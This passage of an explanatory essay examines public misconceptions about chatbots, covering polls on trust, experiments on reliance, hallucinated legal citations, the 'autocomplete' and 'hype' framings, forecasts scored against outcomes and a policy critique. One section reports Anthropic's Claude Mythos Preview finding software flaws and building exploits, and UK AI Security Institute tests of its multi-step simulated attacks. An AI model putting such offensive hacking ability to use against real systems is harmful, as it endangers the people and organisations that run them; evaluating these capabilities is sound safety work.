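Searching a better collection reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents. Newer tools are probably better. A pollster repeating the Searchlight question today would need to add an option such as "it sometimes searches for information, then writes an answer that may not match what it found".

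### Stated trust

Nearly half of Americans may think that ChatGPT retrieves exact answers, but most say they don't trust chatbots. In a poll of 1,019 US adults in the summer of 2024 by the Associated Press, NORC and USAFacts, only 8% thought that chatbots' results were always or often based on facts, and 12% thought the same of AI-assisted search engines. About two-thirds were not very or not at all confident that these tools provide reliable information, according to ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*.

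The two polls were a year apart and surveyed different people, so the comparison is rough. But even if everybody in the 8% believed that chatbots look up their answers in a database, most people with that belief would have to think that chatbots are often wrong. They may imagine a database full of rubbish, or one that somebody has slanted politically. Believing that chatbots use a database therefore doesn't automatically lead people to trust them.

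Later figures look higher mainly because the question was milder. In November 2025 NORC asked 1,090 adults how much they trust information provided by AI. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 5% said "a lot", 45% "some", 31% "not much" and 19% "none". Answers varied greatly with people's use of AI.

| Personal use of AI | Some or a lot of trust | No trust at all |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80% | 2% |
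| Weekly | 73% | 1% |
| Occasional | 56% | 12% |
| Never | 20% | 43% |

NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who distrust AI also tend not to use it, which would produce the same results. Either way, regular users trust AI far more than non-users do, though the Searchlight poll suggests they know no more about how it produces answers. Some of that extra trust is surely deserved, since daily users have seen many correct answers.

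General questions about trust also don't measure how much people's trust varies by task. One man interviewed for the ABC News article used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never ask it about an election. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that trust in AI remained low, although 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about.

### What people accept

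In experiments, people often believe a chatbot even when they could easily doubt it. The Princeton participants accepted about 80% of the invented assistant's wrong answers, and watching a video about word prediction did not lower their overall agreement. This is evidence against the idea that people accept false answers mainly because they think the chatbot looks them up in a database.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people could check any answer online, and some of the chatbot's errors were noticeable without research. When asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot named the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a whole group of species (the right answer was a tigress). Even so, many participants never checked anything, while others checked regardless of the answer. Participants' own characteristics, such as their trust in chatbots, predicted checking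 better than anything about the answer did.

Some checkers also made mistakes, doubting correct answers because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot. People who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. However, people who think of asking a second chatbot may differ from the rest in other ways. Participants who knew more about chatbots did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which gives some support for teaching people how these systems work.

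People also agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers than with the neutral one's. A friendly tone suggests, if anything, a helpful person rather than a database, so people can trust an answer too much for more than one reason.

Srinivasan and Thomason measured doctors' trust in one particular assistant just before each decision. When trust was high, the doctors tended to rely on the assistant too much, and when it was low, too little. But earlier studies they cite found that a person's general tendency to trust technology did not predict reliance. This may be why polls predict behaviour so poorly. A doctor could tell NORC that she has "not much" trust in AI and still follow an assistant that has just been right five times in a row.

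The doctors scored 74% without help, slightly better than the assistant, so always accepting its answers or always ignoring them would have been a poor policy. The researchers tried adjusting the assistant instead of the doctors' beliefs. It gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% across the doctors and a group of laypeople answering science questions. Forcing users to pause reduced overreliance but not underreliance.

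All of these participants learned the right answer after each problem. Chatbot users rarely do, so their trust can stay high for a long time. Schwartz found out about ChatGPT's errors two weeks after filing, from the other side's lawyers.

These experiments don't always compare a chatbot with what people would otherwise use. The UK AI Security Institute made that comparison in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), and the title states the result. For ordinary questions about politics, believing a chatbot may be no worse than believing the first few search results. The danger is greater with obscure facts, such as federal cases on bankruptcy and air travel, because an LLM is more likely to invent something and the user is less able to notice.

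Knowing how a chatbot works doesn't guarantee that people will check its answers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a reporter covering AI who lost a job after publishing quotations that an AI had invented, and a book about AI's effect on truth that contained several false or misattributed quotations. It also describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to check AI-generated material, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

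### Where the database picture might come from

It's unclear whether press coverage misled Schwartz. He had heard about ChatGPT partly from the press, but he described the "super search engine" as his own assumption, and the court's opinion doesn't record what he learned from the coverage.

Some coverage used the language of databases. In March 2023, the month of Schwartz's filing, Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023) described LLMs as systems that "use massive databases of existing information to predict and create content". A reader could take this to mean that LLMs look up their answers or that they predict them. The Associated Press article on the 2024 trust poll was clearer, explaining that these models predict the most plausible next word. The study of health coverage by Zhou's team is better evidence than single sentences like these. Most of the items it examined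 left out how LLMs work, which suggests that people assume they work like something familiar.

Marketing has more directly promoted the idea that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, at least to lawyers. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* quotes Lexis promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext saying that its assistant does not make up facts because it answers only from reliable sources. Those products are connected to legal databases, but the error rates of 17% to 33% show that the advertisements exaggerated what the connection guarantees. The advertisements can't explain what the general public believes, because few people have seen advertisements for legal research software.

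A simpler explanation is that people reason from other software. A chatbot has a box to type in, like a search engine, and a search engine does look things up. The other wrong answers in the Searchlight poll fit this account. A third of respondents thought that programmers had given the chatbot rules for writing, 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions, and 21% thought that the replies were scripted. These are all ways people have traditionally built computer programs, including ELIZA, and none of them resembles the AI in films or news stories.

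No study appears to have tested these explanations against each other. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an article that mentions "massive databases", the same article with an explanation of word prediction, or an unrelated article, and then ask them the Searchlight question. If the first and third groups gave the same answers, the wording of the news would be an unlikely source of the belief.

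The enormous publicity around *Mata* was an unplanned test of whether news coverage can correct what people believe about chatbots. The developer Simon Willison expected the story to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In May 2025, nearly two years after the ruling, he looked at Charlotin's list and found cases from 12 countries, including 20 cases from that month alone (Willison, 2025). The list can't show how many lawyers read about Schwartz and decided to check.

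## The belief that chatbots are only autocomplete or hype

Correcting one wrong belief about chatbots can leave people with another. Someone who learns that an LLM predicts the next word instead of looking up its answers may conclude that it can't do anything difficult. People have been putting this conclusion into memorable phrases since 2021, and it still circulates. Below its headline, spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026) states that even the most advanced models cannot "think", "reason" or "hallucinate" as humans do. The qualifier "as humans do" makes the claim hard to dispute if taken literally, but it is easy to forget, and the claim has no bearing on whether a chatbot's answer is right.

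### Parrots, a blurry JPEG and bullshit

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called LLMs "stochastic parrots" in 2021 because the models string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Lin points out that the phrase was shorthand for a much wider critique, which also covered the models' size, the origins of their training data and the harm that convincing artificial text can do.

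"Autocomplete" is an accurate description of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. But predicting well can require learning other things. There are far too many possible multiplication problems to memorise, so a model that has learned to multiply will predict what follows an equals sign better than one that hasn't. Something similar seems to happen with the meanings of words. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright explains that LLMs start with nothing like a dictionary and end up with a system for representing what words mean. He quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton said that such a system has lots of linguistic knowledge, but that people didn't put it there.

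Developers also train the model further after this stage and may connect it to other software. Lin's example is GeneGPT, in which an LLM still predicts one token at a time but can send requests to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

In February 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of the web. A JPEG saves space by discarding some of a photograph's detail, and the computer fills the gaps with a plausible approximation. The comparison describes an LLM's memory well, and Lin also calls that memory a lossy compression of the training text. It helps explain why ChatGPT could reproduce the format of a court citation better than the citations themselves.

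A compressed copy can't contain anything that was missing from the original, but LLMs have since produced new results. FunSearch, which pairs an LLM with a program that scores its proposals, discovered new mathematical constructions. A later system, AlphaEvolve, matched the best known solutions to most of the 67 mathematical problems it was tested on and improved on several. Many chatbots can also now look up and read sources instead of relying on the compressed copy. PaperQA2, an AI agent that finds and reads whole scientific papers, reached 85.2% precision on questions about the literature. PhD-level experts reached 73.8%, with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

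*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for the truth. Training a model to predict text rewards likely sentences whether or not they are true, and the fake cases in *Mata* are an expected result. The description fits less well when something checks the output, as in FunSearch, where a scoring program rejects a construction that fails, however plausible it looks. Lin adds that such checking works best where explicit criteria exist and less well where people dispute them, so "bullshit" may still be a fairer warning about a chatbot's marriage advice than about its algebra.

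Lin thinks all three phrases became misleading when people took them out of their original arguments and used them as complete accounts of what LLMs are. Lin calls the results "folk theories" and finds them among researchers and policymakers as well as the general public. People can reject these theories without believing that chatbots have minds.

### Forecasts scored against what happened

The claim that chatbots are hype is easier to test than the claim that they are autocomplete, because forecasts can be compared with outcomes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies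 were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
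| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

*Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most. The third row measures a task by how long it would take a skilled person.*

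The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate seems to have been nearly three decades too late, because in September 2026 OpenAI's AI produced what looks like a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation offers a million dollars each. Formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

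Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that AI might well match people at most work by 2030, and someone else might have scored different forecasts. Still, Todd's own numbers were also too low. The forecasters were right on the important point that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Their misses in the table are mostly larger for AI's test results than for how much people use it. Companies work hard to raise test scores, so a high score can come well before anyone has worked out how to use the ability behind it.

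An earlier forecasting tournament makes it less likely that Todd chose convenient examples. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. Four of the questions concerned AI tests, including when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. The same forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low estimates for AI.

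People who expect AI to improve slowly don't necessarily underrate today's chatbots, but in a fast-moving field they can soon end up doing so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Members of the public predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete three-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR estimated that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could already handle tasks of three hours and six minutes. The median member of the public expected eight-hour tasks in 2037, while experts expected them by 2030 and superforecasters by 2028.

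The superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. They rated how much AI will change society by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8. Those who had answered nine months earlier raised their average estimate by 0.39 points, while the public's average rose by 0.07.

### A gap of 8 points, printed as 70

Stanford HAI's widely read annual review, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives two very different figures for how much work experts expect generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) to assist. According to its chapter highlights, experts expect the technology to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%, which appears to be a huge gap. Later, the same chapter gives the experts' median as 18%.

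The second figure is correct. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel study the chapter cites, reports a median of 18% from 339 experts. The gap is therefore about 8 points, and quoting the highlight exaggerates how dismissive the public is or how excited the experts are.

The data so far don't show whether the public's guess or the experts' will be closer. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, workers reported using generative AI for 4.1% of work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each quarter, it will reach about 12% at the end of 2030, close to the public's guess. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each quarter, it will reach about 19%, close to the experts'.

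Experts expected faster progress than the public did on most of the panel's questions, and their forecast for the 2030 FrontierMath score was 25 points higher. But the public gave AI a better chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and seems to have been closer, perhaps because they knew less about how difficult these problems are. This suggests that ordinary people don't always underrate AI.

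### Disliking AI and doubting it

Many of the gaps pollsters report between experts and the public concern whether AI is good rather than whether it works. In a Pew survey cited in the Stanford report, 73% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, against 23% of US adults. In the same research, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. People who think AI will put cashiers and journalists out of work are unlikely to think it is useless. They may think it is more capable than the experts do, and like it less for that reason.

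Another Pew question comes closer to measuring dismissal. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's science and society research, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that 21% of Americans thought AI was being made a bigger deal than it really is, 36% thought it was being described about right, and another 36% thought it was being made a smaller deal than it is. As Yam described it, the question did not mention the media, though people often take it to be about them. "Bigger deal" is also vague, since someone who fears AI and someone who admires it could both say that it deserves more attention.

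A minority of people in the United States believe that AI is overhyped, though half the population does not use chatbots. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked those non-users about five possible reasons for not using them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
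| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

About 23% of US adults never use chatbots and give distrust of their accuracy as a major reason (45% of the 51% who never use them). That doubt is reasonable, but it differs from believing that chatbots can do nothing useful, which was not among the reasons respondents could choose. Some of the people who are "not interested" may believe it, while others may have no use for a chatbot or may object to AI on principle. Non-use also varies greatly by age, from 34% of people under 30 to 77% of people over 64.

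Experts have misperceptions too. Nearly 80% of the AI experts Pew surveyed thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. People who work with the technology every day may mistake ordinary lack of contact for dismissal. There are also real sceptics, including a camp that the newsletter Understanding AI describes as considering AI "practically useless". Few of its members attended a Berkeley AI conference to argue that view. It is hard to tell from any of these polls how many such sceptics there are.

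### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which would soon exceed the public's forecast. The company withheld the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), only about 50 organisations got access, including Microsoft and Apple. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

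A warning like this is also good advertising. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) noted that awe at Anthropic's technology helps its business, and might help it sell shares if it goes public, as rumours suggested. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the well-known AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results. After a columnist called the decision a "terrifying warning sign", the headline of Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* presented terror and hype as alternatives.

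Entrepreneur listed David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, among critics who accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means bending regulation to suit one's own company, but the magazine explained it as using safety warnings as a marketing strategy. The Star quoted Sacks as saying that the world had "no choice" but to take the threat seriously. He could sincerely hold both views, because a company can exploit a real danger. Knowing the company's motive therefore doesn't settle whether the model can break into computers.

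The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been running cyber tests on AI models since 2023, tested that directly by comparing Mythos with earlier models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports some improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, and calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models". In May, the institute tested a newer version. That version completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

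The institute's estimate of how long such abilities take to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks, so Anthropic was less far ahead than its announcement might have suggested. This gives LeCun some support, although GPT-5.5 was not a small, cheap model.

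The Decoder also describes important limits of the tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security software, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

Anthropic had also warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. By 20 May that fear was "looking overstated", according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), which found a more measured reaction among security professionals than among governments. A quiet month is weak evidence either way, because we would see one if the danger had been exaggerated and also if restricting access had worked. People who called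 the warning marketing were wrong if they meant that the model couldn't do what Anthropic described, but they may have been right that the alarm was greater than the danger.

### What dismissal costs

The best-measured harm is that people reject correct answers. Lin describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. Most of GPT-4's advantage did not carry over to the doctors' final answers, much as doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment rejected correct diagnoses when their trust was low.

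The trial can't show that dismissal caused the loss, because some of the doctors may have asked poor questions or run out of time. In a follow-up with the same cases, the doctor and the AI each made an independent assessment, and the AI then combined the two. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82% to 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. This procedure made the AI hard to ignore, but it also meant the doctors didn't have to work out what to ask, so either change could explain the gain.

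People who never use a chatbot may also lose time. In the FRED figures, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and workers' own estimates suggest that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, each saved roughly 5.6% of theirs, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Non-users might save less, because people whose jobs suit AI probably took it up first. Some people also have reasons other than doubt for not using AI.

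The claim that this belief makes people less safe rests mostly on argument so far. Lin thinks that treating LLMs as mere parrots leads people to underestimate the risks of unreliability, scale and misuse, but doesn't estimate how many people it leaves exposed. Someone who believes that chatbots produce only clumsy, generic text will look for clumsy text when judging whether an email is a scam. A fluent message that mentions her employer and last week's conference will pass that test. The same belief could make her less wary of political persuasion, because she would assume that a patient, well-informed correspondent must be a person. To measure this, researchers would have to ask people what they think chatbots can write and then see whether those with the lowest opinion are the easiest to fool. Those people might instead be suspicious of everything online and hard to fool.

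The Mythos case suggests that this belief could harm organisations in a similar way. After its tests, the AI Security Institute recommended the ordinary precautions of installing updates regularly and controlling who has access to systems. A small company whose owner had read that the warning was marketing might put off these precautions, and small, weakly defended networks are the ones the institute thought the model could attack. This too is an inference, since nobody has traced a break-in to such a decision.

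Rules on AI use can also reflect dismissive beliefs. Lin examined the AI policies of three organisations that publish research, as they stood on 1 April 2026. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both warned that some LLMs have no information from after a certain date, which overlooks chatbots that search the web. Both also stated that AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats creative and critical thinking as all-or-nothing abilities. A more useful rule would be based on how reliably a given system performs a specific task.

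The two publishers also warn authors about copied passages, as if an LLM were a store of other people's sentences. Lin thinks chatbots more often borrow the structure of someone's argument and reword it, which a search for matching text won't find. Lin approves of much in the policies, including the requirements that authors disclose AI use and verify citations.

One analysis Lin cites measured the effect of journals' AI policies. About 70% of the journals had one, usually requiring authors to disclose AI use. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, authors rarely disclosed it, and its rate was not detectably lower in journals with a policy. An outdated idea of what chatbots do may be part of the reason, but even an up-to-date rule would fail if authors ignored it and editors couldn't tell.
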